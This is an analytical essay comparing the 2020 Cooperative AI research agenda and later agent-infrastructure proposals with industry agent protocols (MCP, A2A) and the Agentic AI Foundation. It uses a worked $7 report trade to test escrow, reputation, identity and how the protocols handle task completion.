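# Agent protocols and cooperative institutions: what the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda asked for and what industry built

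## What researchers asked for in 2020 and 2025

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf, such as booking a flight, answering a supplier's email or buying a market report. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Unlike a chatbot, which only exchanges text with its user, an agent acts directly on websites, accounts and other programs. Unlike ordinary software, it can work from loose instructions. Two agents that deal with each other need a protocol, a published set of rules for the messages programs exchange. Companies began releasing agent protocols in late 2024, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from the AI company Anthropic and, in 2025, Agent2Agent (A2A) from Google.

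A common message format lets two agents understand each other but gives neither a reason to keep its commitments. Before the industry's protocols existed, researchers had argued that agents would also need institutions, meaning shared rules, reputations and means of enforcement that make cooperation worthwhile. Whether the protocols amount to such institutions depends on what the researchers meant, which two papers from 2020 and 2025 explain in the most detail.

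*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Most of the eight authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They distinguished the field from alignment, the problem of getting an agent to want what its principal wants. They called alignment a "vertical" problem, because one party is clearly in charge, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, because it involves several principals whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one, since a perfectly loyal agent will cheat on behalf of a seller who wants it to.

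The difficult cases are mixed-motive interactions, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They are also common. Two players who have two options each and rank the possible outcomes can face 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Yet machine learning had become famous for chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues made a crude count of citations by sorting papers with keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". They found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

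The 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues covers four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding another agent's preferences is sometimes enough for cooperation, and where several good outcomes compete, talking helps the players settle on one. Neither helps much when a party gains by breaking its word. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the agenda's version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. Both already know everything about the game, so more information would not help them. A conditional commitment can help. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best reply is to cooperate.

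An institution is usually what makes such a commitment binding. Dafoe and colleagues define institutions as "a system of beliefs, norms, or rules" that sets the rules of the game for a group. A cooperative institution supports cooperation, mainly by solving coordination problems and aligning incentives. Dafoe and colleagues also cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or changing the game, is harder and more important than playing a given game well.

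### One trade and three repairs

A small purchase shows what changing the game means. A buyer's agent wants a report that is worth $10 to its principal. The report costs the seller $4 to make, and the price is $7, paid in advance. If the seller delivers the report, the buyer and seller each gain $3 (10 − 7 and 7 − 4). If the seller takes the money and delivers nothing, it gains $7 and the buyer loses $7. Cheating therefore earns the seller $4 more, the cost of the work it skips. A buyer who expects to meet this seller only once can see that and refuses to buy, so both miss out on a trade worth $6 to the two of them.

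The seller's promise to deliver changes none of these numbers, and game theorists call such a promise cheap talk. Paying makes sense only if the buyer is at least 70% sure of delivery, because a 70% chance of $10 is worth the $7 at risk. The promise gives the buyer no reason to be more confident, since a dishonest seller would make it just as readily as an honest one.

With escrow, the buyer pays $7 to a third party, who passes it to the seller when the report arrives and otherwise returns it. The seller still gains $3 by delivering and gets nothing by failing to deliver, so delivery is the better choice even between strangers who will never meet again. Escrow is a commitment device, which is anything that leaves a party worse off for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change an option's payoff, from "hard" ones, which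 remove the option. They also separate commitments that one party can make alone from those that need the consent of several. Escrow needs consent from both sides, and its payment is conditional on delivery.

The weak point of escrow is the event that triggers payment. A program can check whether a file has arrived much more easily than whether it is any good. Suppose a worthless file costs the seller nothing and the escrow holder catches it with probability q. Cheating then brings the seller 7(1 − q) dollars on average, against $3 for honest work, so honesty pays only if q is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Asking the buyer to confirm delivery gives the buyer a reason to cheat instead, because a buyer who denies receipt keeps the report and gets its $7 back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across company boundaries, recommends naming arbitrators,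 standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value commitments, but acknowledges that such a process works only at human speed. A human arbitrator would probably cost more than the $6 total gain from this trade.

Repeated dealing needs no third party. Suppose the same buyer wants a new report every week, and stops buying for good after one failure. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that the seller expects to earn from the next sale; it is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the next sale may never happen. An honest seller earns $3 now, 3δ from the next sale, 3δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A cheat earns $7 once. Honesty pays if

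3/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, that is, if δ ≥ 4/7.

If the seller discounts future sales only because the relationship might end, it must see at least a 57% chance of another sale each time to stay honest. The arrangement fails if the end date is known. The seller will cheat on the last sale because it has nothing left to lose, so the buyer expects this and declines. The sale before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. Dafoe and colleagues note the same problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length.

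Most buyers on an open network will not return every week to the same seller. Reputation extends the effect of repeated dealing to them. Each buyer records what happened and later buyers read the record, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses the business of all of them. If the record is accurate and everyone consults it, the condition is again δ ≥ 4/7. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as collateral, a valuable asset that its owner can lose by misbehaving.

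The collateral is worthless if the seller can abandon it and start again under a new name. If buyers trust strangers and a new name costs c dollars, a seller who cheats and then buys a new name saves $4 of work and spends c. Cheating is therefore more profitable whenever c is below $4, however carefully buyers read the records. (If the seller waits until the next sale to buy the new name, the threshold is slightly higher, at 4/δ.) On most of the internet, c is close to zero.

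*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes a general version of this problem. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some players leave each round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past conduct of every name but not who is behind it. If names are fixed and no more than half the players leave each round, a simple rule can sustain full cooperation: players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defect against anyone who broke it. If new names are free, this rule fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer. A harsher rule, under which everyone defects forever after a single defection, can sustain cooperation in theory, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players make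 mistakes at a small rate, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have built a record.

In the report trade, dues could mean that a new seller gives its first report away. The seller would spend $4 and forgo the $3 profit an established seller would have made, so a new name would in effect cost $7. But a seller with fewer than three reports to sell would never recover the $4 and would stay out, however honest. An entry fee of $4 would likewise shut out anyone with only one report to sell. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that gives each person a single lifelong identifier per marketplace without revealing who the person is, and they show that standard encryption techniques can produce it.

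AI agents make the problem worse, since a principal can start and end them at will. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats agents' promises as cheap talk because such agents may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity requires. One identifier per agent would not help, because one person can run thousands of agents. A one-per-person scheme works for agents only if each agent's identifier can be traced to a person or company.

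### Conventions, norms and formal rules

Dafoe and colleagues use the word "institution" broadly, and the differences between the kinds it covers matter for judging a protocol. A convention, such as driving on one side of the road, is a pattern of expectations that sustains itself because nobody gains by departing from it once others follow it. A norm adds informal punishment, as when buyers shun a seller who cheated someone else. Formal institutions, such as a constitution or a court system, also assign roles, powers and resources.

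On this account, a shared message format is a convention. Agents that adopt it can communicate, and an agent that departs from it only excludes itself. Conventions are enough when the parties want the same thing, but the $7 seller can follow the format exactly and still keep the money. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) says that in agent marketplaces, protocols for bidding, reputation and communication "function as institutional constraints". A message format alone constrains agents only by limiting which messages they can send. A protocol that holds payment until delivery, or shows the next buyer the seller's record, constrains the seller in the way the 2020 agenda required.

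Institutions also differ in whether a central authority sets the rules or the agents themselves must reward and punish one another because there is no trusted authority. Dafoe and colleagues use file-sharing networks to show how informal customs can move towards formal rules. Users may at first refuse to share with people who share nothing, and the software can later enforce the same rule by slowing the service to those people. Reputation can work without a central authority, though Dafoe and colleagues think one can often improve it.

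Beyond enforcement, the 2020 agenda covers bargaining and group decisions. In the report trade, any price between $4 and $10 leaves both sides better off, and bargaining decides how they split the $6 gain. Dafoe and colleagues wanted formal negotiation protocols for this, along with methods that agents can compute in reasonable time. If ten buyers pool their money for one report, they must choose its subject. This is a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. Arrow's theorem, the field's best-known result, shows that no voting rule can in general meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator. Later research has looked for conditions worth relaxing and for fair ways to divide costs and rewards.

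Mechanism design starts from a desirable outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested agents will produce it, if possible by telling the truth. Suppose two sellers can write the report, one at a cost of $4 and the other at $7, and the buyer knows neither figure. The buyer can ask for sealed bids, give the job to the lowest bidder and pay the amount of the next-lowest bid. The first seller can do no better than bid its true cost of $4. It wins and receives $7, and a higher bid would either leave that payment unchanged or lose the job. Dafoe and colleagues stress that such results exist only in "islands of possibility", where preferences have the right structure. They hoped machine learning could help find new mechanisms, though perhaps with rules that people can no longer read or prove things about.

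They also warned that cooperation, which by definition benefits those who take part, can harm everyone else. Reputation systems on dark-web markets, for example, help criminals trust one another. Bidders in an auction can cooperate by fixing prices, and the researchers cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion between firms even without explicit communication. If all the sellers of reports used a shared channel to hold the price at $9, both sides would still gain from each trade, but the buyer's gain would fall from $3 to $1.

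Coercion is harder to separate from cooperation. An agent that understands a partner's needs also understands its weaknesses, and a device that makes promises credible makes threats credible too. For example, a buyer who can ruin a seller's record can demand a refund for a good report. A designer could not simply remove coercion, because much cooperation depends on it. A contract works because each party accepts punishment for breach. Dafoe and colleagues suggest, but leave as an open question, that commitments requiring several parties' consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation more than commitments one party can make alone.

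The baseline hypothesis of the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda is that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative ability tend to improve welfare. The agenda gives three reasons. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. Increases in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when all chess players train harder. And larger cooperative structures seem to have outcompeted small parasitic ones over the course of evolution and history. The first two reasons depend on the gains being broadly distributed. Coercive skill does not cancel out if one side has most of it, and harm to outsiders is more than a side effect if most people are outsiders. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect that a standard serving a few large firms and their customers would improve welfare.

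They also wanted research to start early. Cooperation depends on established vocabularies, precedents and protocols, and they worried that society would lock in poor ones by accident.

### Nine pieces of agent infrastructure

By 2025 agents built on language models could browse websites and buy goods, with varying reliability, and the requests became more concrete. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings and affect them. They compare it to road safety. Training a model to behave well resembles driver education, whereas infrastructure resembles traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Roads need both. The authors sort infrastructure by function, into attributing actions and properties to someone, shaping interactions,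 and responding to harm. They describe nine parts:

- Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal identity, such as a person or a company.
- Certification lets someone make, verify and revoke claims about an agent, for instance about which tools it can use.
- Agent IDs identify individual running copies of an agent and can carry its certificates.
- Agent channels keep agents' traffic to a digital service apart from other traffic.
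- Oversight layers flag doubtful actions and let a person or a trusted system intervene.
- Inter-agent communication covers the rules and systems through which agents notify each other, coordinate and negotiate.
- Commitment devices enforce agreements between agents, for example through escrow.
- Incident reporting collects accounts of harmful events, from agents as well as from people.
- Rollbacks void or undo an agent's actions, such as a mistaken payment.

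Several of these apply directly to the $7 trade. Identity binding makes it harder to start over under a new name, because the new name is still tied to the same person. It is also the usual defence against Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many false identities. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded the music service Spotify of millions of dollars with synthetic songs and fake listener accounts; the same method would fill a seller's record with fake praise. A trusted intermediary could keep identities private and release them only when someone needs legal recourse, though any such store can leak, and less anonymity can endanger whistleblowers.

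For commitment, Chan and colleagues see the most short-term promise in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pay out when a stated condition holds. Two agents can use them much as two people would. Like the escrow described above, a smart contract needs a reliable digital source to confirm the condition, and no such source exists for something like the appearance of a building. Rollbacks can soften the consequences of a bad trade, but some harms can't be reversed, and a user who can always reverse a payment has less reason to watch the agent that makes it.

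The paper describes its list as incomplete and infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, not a full solution. For instance, tracing an agent to its owner does not determine whether the owner is liable for what the agent did.

The requests have changed little since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on "infrastructure and institutions for AI agents". Its lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, and it drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report on managing the risks of agents includes traceable identity, auditability and multi-agent stability among its ten principles, and finds that practices for multi-agent systems are among the least mature. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* again lists commitment devices and reputation, but notes that reputation depends on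 persistent identity. It adds claims that an agent can prove without revealing the underlying details. For example, a buyer could show that it has $7 without disclosing its bank balance.

### One checklist, three tests

The 2020 and 2025 lists overlap without coinciding. Merged, they give ten functions against which to hold any standard for agents.

| Function | Dafoe and colleagues | Chan and colleagues | In the $7 trade |
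|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and bargaining | Communication; negotiation protocols | Inter-agent communication | Can the two agents settle on a price? |
| Identity | Verified identity, in support of reputation | Identity binding; agent IDs | Who owes the buyer a report? |
| Credible claims | Costly signals; verifiable records | Certification | Can the seller show that it is able to deliver? |
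| Commitment | Commitment devices; contracts | Commitment devices | Does the money wait for delivery? |
| Reputation and sanctions | Reputation systems; norms | Not among the nine | Will the next buyer learn of a failure, and act on it? |
| Collective choice | Social choice; mechanism design | Not among the nine | Who sets the rules of the market, and how? |
| Oversight | Outside the institutions agenda | Oversight layers; agent channels | Can the buyer's principal stop the payment? |
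| Incident reporting | Outside the institutions agenda | Incident reporting | Who hears about a fraud? |
| Redress | Arbitration; legal enforcement | Rollbacks | Can the buyer get its $7 back? |
| Limits on abuse | Warnings on exclusion, collusion and coercion | Warnings on lock-in and incompatible systems | Can an honest newcomer sell, and can sellers fix prices? |

The gaps reflect different concerns. Dafoe and colleagues take each agent's preferences as given and ask how to give agents an incentive to be honest, so they emphasize reputation and mechanism design. Chan and colleagues also plan for agents that malfunction or that attackers hijack, and incentives can't correct either problem. Escrow protects buyers from a dishonest seller, but if an honest seller's agent sends the wrong file to four hundred customers, someone needs to notice, stop the agent and reverse the payments. Reputation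 appears in the 2025 paper mostly as an open question about whether agent IDs would need a reviewing system to be useful.

Three tests then apply to each function. A function is specified if a published standard defines the message, record or procedure that performs it, which can be checked by reading the standard. It is in use if deployed agents rely on it. This has to be measured, because a company's announcement of support shows only that use is possible. It is effective if it changes behaviour as intended, which has to be shown by experiments or records of real transactions. Escrow, for example, is effective if sellers deliver more often with it than without it.

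Older internet systems have failed at each of the later stages, and Chan and colleagues recount two such failures. The Border Gateway Protocol, through which networks tell one another which routes they can carry, lets any network claim any route. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home took the site down worldwide. A version with verifiable claims has been specified, but networks have been slow to adopt it. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, got further, and many sites displayed its certificate. But the company often carried out no checks, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without the certificate.

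## Who built the standards, and for what purpose

Companies wrote the agent standards deliberately and gave them steering committees, whereas Dafoe and colleagues had feared that society would settle on poor agent protocols by accident. The companies explained publicly that the purpose was to connect software from different vendors. Their launch announcements of 2024 and 2025 do not discuss the central problem of the 2020 agenda, which is how to get agents to keep commitments when their principals' interests conflict.

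### From a connector to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 to connect AI assistants to the places where companies keep data, such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gives the aim as helping AI models "produce better, more relevant responses". Before MCP, every new data source needed its own connector. If ten assistants each had to reach fifty data sources, developers might have to write 500 connectors. With a shared standard, they adapt each assistant and each source once, for a total of 60 adaptations. That saving does not depend on anyone's honesty, and a company's assistant and its database have no conflicting interests, so this purpose required no institution.

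Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. The protocol lets one agent find another and hand it a task, even if different vendors built them. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, told business customers that their agents could now "work across their entire enterprise application estates". In their main example, a manager asks an agent to find software engineers who fit a job listing, that agent gets candidates from specialized agents, and another agent later helps with background checks. Every agent in the example works for the employer. If the candidate also had an agent, the two sides would have to bargain over salary, and each could gain by misleading the other about the salary it would accept.

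One of A2A's five design principles concerns security, which here means checking who is calling and what the caller may do. The founder of Supertab, a payments company among the launch partners, came closer to what the 2020 Cooperative AI agenda described. He or she expected agents to "pay for, charge for, and exchange services" as human businesses do.

Four employees of Google Cloud and Google's Business Application Platform wrote the A2A launch post. It mentions neither the 2020 agenda nor DeepMind, the part of Google where seven of the agenda's eight authors worked. DeepMind researchers may still have advised the A2A team privately. Rao Surapaneni, the first of the post's four authors, later told a reporter for Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that the founding hypothesis was that "customers are deploying agentic systems from multiple technology providers"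 and need those systems to work together. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) likewise describes a need for a "common language".

On 23 June 2025 Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members. The Linux Foundation (2025) again gave the purpose as scaling agents "across enterprise environments". But Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025) ended Google's own announcement, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, by writing that the company and its partners were still working towards further standards for "trustworthy agent identity, delegated agent authority, governance policy, agent security and reputation".

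That list overlaps heavily with what researchers had requested, and it is the best evidence that the gaps were not an oversight. Google's team knew that a message format was incomplete but released it first. This made commercial sense, because a standard that requires less of its adopters spreads faster. Cisco had also started early on part of the list. Its AGNTCY project, which the Linux Foundation took on in July 2025, offers agent identity, messaging and tools for tracing what agents did. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer quoted by the Linux Foundation (2026), called A2A "the syntactic layer" and saw an opportunity to build "richer semantics" on top of it.

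IBM's research division launched a competitor to A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation the same month. *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced on 29 August that ACP would merge into A2A. IBM's team wound down its work on ACP, and IBM joined the seven founding companies on A2A's steering committee.

The merger makes sense as a coordination game. Suppose each company gains 3 if both use its format, 2 if both use the other's, and 1 if they use different ones. Each prefers its own format, but would rather accept the rival's than have two formats. Once both use the same format, leaving it would reduce a company's gain from 2 or 3 to 1. The agreement therefore needs no enforcement, which makes it a convention in the 2020 agenda's sense.

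Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block then helped to set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) within the Linux Foundation to host agent standards. It opened on 9 December 2025 with MCP, Block's agent software goose, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents. According to the launch announcement, the foundation would "advance the adoption of leading open source AI projects". Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said in the announcement that MCP had begun as an internal project to solve a problem the company's own teams faced. Nick Cooper of OpenAI hoped for agent development that was "more predictable, interoperable, and safe", but he did not discuss what safety requires when agents with different principals interact.

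A2A followed eight months later. The Agentic AI Foundation announced the move on 17 August 2026 in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and the A2A project confirmed on 27 August, in *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), that the foundation had accepted it. Some secondary sources date the move too early. AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, for example, placed both protocols in the new foundation in March 2026, probably because the Linux Foundation hosted both.

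Competition has continued despite consolidation. In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face released Agentic Resource Discovery, another open protocol for finding services. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) quotes David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who told her that organisations were in a "land grab". She also points out that whoever controls how agents find services influences which services they find easily. An honest newcomer therefore has a stake in how these directories work, even though directories do not move money or judge conduct.

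### Earlier attempts by design

Researchers wrote rules for software agents for decades before companies had many agents to govern. In the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, a program with a job to assign, called the manager, broadcasts a description of the job, the qualifications required and the deadline for bids. Suitable programs bid, the manager awards the job to one of them, and the winner reports back when it has finished. Smith designed the protocol for computers that shared a goal, such as a network of sensors, so bidders would gain nothing by exaggerating. In the report trade, the protocol would help the buyer find a seller but would offer no remedy if the seller kept the $7. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the scheme to self-interested agents in the 1990s, with contracts that let either side withdraw by paying a penalty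 set in advance.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that companies and universities formed in 1996, specified the messages in more detail. Its agent communication language labels each message as one of 22 acts, such as inform, request, propose or refuse, and defines each act by what the sender believes and intends. An agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content and does not think the receiver already knows it. FIPA also standardized a version of the contract net and a directory where agents advertise services.

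FIPA's language formally prohibited lying, but nobody can check from outside what a program believes, so the rule couldn't make a seller's promise to deliver credible. Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh both raised versions of this objection in the late 1990s. Singh wanted to define messages by the public commitments they create, because an observer can check whether a commitment such as "I will deliver by Friday" is kept.

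Electronic institutions came closest to what Dafoe and colleagues later wanted. Researchers in Barcelona developed them from the 1990s, using a Spanish fish auction as their model. A designer defines roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and a series of scenes, such as admission, bidding and settlement. Norms connect the scenes, so a buyer who wins a lot must pay before leaving. In later versions, every agent sends its messages through software called a governor, which passes on only what the rules allow at that point, so an agent cannot skip the payment. A governor could hold the $7 until a report arrives but, like the escrow holder, could not easily check the report's quality.

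None of these designs became a common standard for commerce, although researchers used FIPA's language widely. This is probably partly because few companies ran autonomous agents in the 1990s and 2000s, and companies that wanted to connect their systems could use simpler web services. FIPA's messages also relied on a shared vocabulary for each subject, which someone had to write and everyone had to adopt. An electronic institution also required a full specification of permitted steps and an operator that all participants trusted. Language models have removed some of this work, because agents built on them can read ordinary prose. The first design principle that Surapaneni and colleagues list for A2A is to let agents work together in "their natural, unstructured modalities".

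It would be unfair to fault companies merely for starting without a complete institutional design, since Dafoe and colleagues include among institutions those that emerge by trial and error and are formalized later. MCP, which was meant for reaching a company's own data, may be going through such a process. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) explains that developers traditionally registered an application with a service in advance, which gave the two sides some basis for trust. MCP connects programs that have never dealt with each other, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. Its maintainers responded by proposing identity documents and trusted registries.

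### An institution among firms

Representation on the Agentic AI Foundation's governing board depends on membership tier. Eight Platinum members each have a guaranteed seat, for dues of $350,000, or $370,000 for a company outside the Linux Foundation. They are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the tier is full. Gold members pay $200,000 or $220,000 and share an elected seat, which went to Zhong Wu of Shopify in January 2026. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size and whether they already belong to the Linux Foundation, and the foundation lists no board seat among their benefits.

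Universities, nonprofits and government bodies can join free as Associates, without votes or board representation. In May 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) welcomed Consumer Reports, several universities and the U.S. Army in this tier. Consumer Reports, which tests products for American shoppers, has perhaps the clearest duty to buyers of any member, but it has no vote. An earlier version of the foundation's membership page, *Members*, listed "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions" only under Platinum. The later version instead offers Platinum members "direct input" on strategy, new projects and policy.

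The board appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to set the requirements for new projects and review proposals for them. Anyone can watch its meetings. Nalley, who chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services, presents this structure as a way to keep the standards out of "the proprietary control of a few companies". It prevents control by one company, but eight companies hold all the committee's seats. The projects' own maintainers handle changes to the protocols. In March 2026, according to AI Central, MCP's full team of core maintainers still had to review every proposed change, though they planned to delegate more.

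The foundation is an institution by the 2020 agenda's definition, and it solves a problem of trust. While Google owned A2A, a competitor that built products on it risked a later change in Google's favour. Google could have promised never to make such a change, but the promise would not have been binding. Giving the protocol to a body that Google does not control alone worked as a commitment device, because it made the promise much harder to break. The Agentic AI Foundation gives a similar account, saying that A2A's partners include direct competitors who will cooperate only if no single participant is in charge.

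The companies made that commitment to one another, and it does not bind their agents. The membership page covers fees, seats and benefits but has no rules on how members' agents must treat their trading partners. Preventing Google from changing the message format alone does not help a buyer whose $7 has disappeared. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, for purposes such as connecting agents to tools, routing their traffic, training them and running them in isolation. None is a reputation system, an escrow service or a way to settle disputes.

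The foundation could still become a place where such rules develop. By February 2026 its board had set up seven working groups, including ones on identity and trust, agentic commerce, and governance and risk. The identity group is meant to work out how agents can establish trust for transactions while a person stays involved. Members of every tier can take part, but the groups only make proposals. The board and technical committee decide what to do with them.

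### What the adoption counts can show

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members on 22 October 2026, about six times the 49 named in its launch announcement, though Axios puts the starting number below 40. For MCP, the most impressive figures are monthly downloads of its developer kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build on the protocol. AI Central and The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* both give a monthly download figure without saying where it comes from.

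| Measure | Figures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Published MCP servers (programs that offer data or tools to agents) | More than 10,000 in December 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| Monthly downloads of MCP developer kits | 97 million by February 2026 | AI Central |
| Monthly downloads of MCP | More than 110 million in May 2026 | The Sociable |
| Organisations supporting A2A | More than 50 in April 2025; more than 150 in April 2026 | Linux Foundation |
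| Members of the Agentic AI Foundation | 146 in February 2026 | Nalley |
| Members of the Agentic AI Foundation | 305 in October 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation |

These numbers are strong evidence that many developers build with MCP, but a poor guide to how much agents use it. Automated systems can download the same kit each time they rebuild or test a program, so a single team can account for thousands of downloads, and a published server may have no users at all. Membership shows only that an organisation has paid its dues or qualified for free entry. A2A's launch supporters included consultancies such as McKinsey and KPMG, which can advise clients on a protocol without running it. In August 2026 the project claimed "over 150 organizations", no more than it had claimed in April.

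Popularity on GitHub, the site where developers share code, is equally hard to interpret. The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that A2A had more than 22,000 stars, which are bookmarks users give to projects they like. A project page of the Agentic AI Foundation shows 6,198 stars, down 70% on the previous year, but does not state the period. The lower figure probably counts only new stars, which would mean interest has cooled since the launch year. The same page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, which is better evidence of sustained work on the code but does not show that A2A is being used.

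Customers describe slower adoption than the endorsements suggest. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data said that companies are still building agents for single tasks. His firm uses MCP heavily and A2A much less, though he expects that to change. Matthias Zieger of the software company Digital.ai likewise described large enterprises as "still in the very early phases".

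The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard way for its phone assistant to hand tasks to agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect with such assistants, so that users can send messages and start calls by asking. These uses cross company boundaries, but the assistant and the app are carrying out one user's request, so the uses resemble Google's hiring example more than a sale between strangers. The foundation also describes shopping and merchant agents that communicate over A2A and use a separate payment protocol, AP2, to authorize purchases. This is closer to the report trade because the buyer and seller want different prices.

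None of these counts separates agents that serve one principal from agents whose principals have conflicting interests. Even an exact count of A2A messages would include frauds and honest sales without distinguishing them. Zieger worried about trust when one agent passes a task to others and one of those, perhaps from another vendor, changes a company's live systems. He thinks the problem of how such an agent can prove its identity and authority outside a single vendor's products is unsolved.

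## What the messaging standards let agents say

Anyone can check what A2A and MCP require, though it is hard to measure how agents use them. Both specifications follow a convention that internet engineers set in 1997. MUST marks a rule that software has to follow to comply. SHOULD marks a rule a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. Where a specification has no rule, each developer decides. These differences matter little inside one company, but a seller who wants to cheat strangers can exploit any freedom the rules allow.

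### An order placed through A2A

A2A reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, according to DEV Community's *A2A v1.0.0 Is Live*. Microsoft (2026) described it as the first stable version ready for production. In A2A, a client asks for work and a remote agent does it. The client cannot see the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plans. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client gets an Agent Card, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

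Suppose the seller of the $7 report runs a remote agent. The buyer's agent first fetches the seller's Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a standard address on the seller's website. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the card describes the agent's identity, skills, service address and login requirements, and lists optional features such as live progress updates. Clients that log in may get a longer version, with skills the seller doesn't advertise publicly.

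The standard address helps only buyers who already know the seller's website. Finding an unfamiliar seller takes a directory, which A2A leaves to others to provide. Sellers also write their own cards. Version 1.0 lets a seller sign its card, which can show who issued the card but not whether the seller writes good reports. A seller that has cheated customers can still list "market analysis" as a skill.

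The buyer's agent then sends a message, made of parts that can hold text, files or structured data. The order could be one sentence of plain English. The seller's agent can reply with a single message, which suits a quick question and leaves nothing to track, or it can open a task, which it must give a unique ID. The specification is inconsistent about how fast the reply must come. One passage requires it immediately, and another makes the client wait by default until the task ends or pauses.

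A typical task is first "submitted" and then "working". If the buyer's agent forgot to say which year the report should cover, the seller's agent moves the task to "input required" and asks. The buyer's agent answers with the same task ID, and work continues. A similar state, "auth required", pauses the task until the client supplies a login or a permission. The buyer's agent can track the task by requesting its current state, which every remote agent must allow. Live updates and automatic notifications are optional, and an agent whose card doesn't list them must return an error when asked for them.

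A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. In the report trade, the seller's agent attaches the report as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and marks the task completed. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines "completed" as finished successfully, but the seller's agent makes that judgement about its own work, and no state records whether the buyer agrees. The agent could send a blank file and still mark the task completed, so an escrow holder who released the $7 at that point would be relying on the seller's word.

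In the A2A Protocol, a finished task accepts no more messages. An unhappy buyer has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one, and the seller's agent can reject it. The buyer's agent can ask to cancel a task before it finishes, but the protocol does not guarantee that this will succeed, and its core cancel operation has no step for returning money.

Two smaller freedoms could also hurt the buyer. If the connection drops just after the order, the buyer's agent may not know whether the order arrived. The seller's agent may use the message's ID to recognize a duplicate, but it doesn't have to, so sending the order again could buy two reports. The seller's agent may also return fewer messages from the task's history than the buyer's agent requests, so a buyer who might later need evidence should keep a separate copy.

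### A tool call through MCP

In MCP, the client is part of an AI application, such as an assistant, and the server is a program that offers tools, which are functions a model can call. The server side doesn't need an agent. A seller without one could still offer reports through a tool named, say, "order_report".

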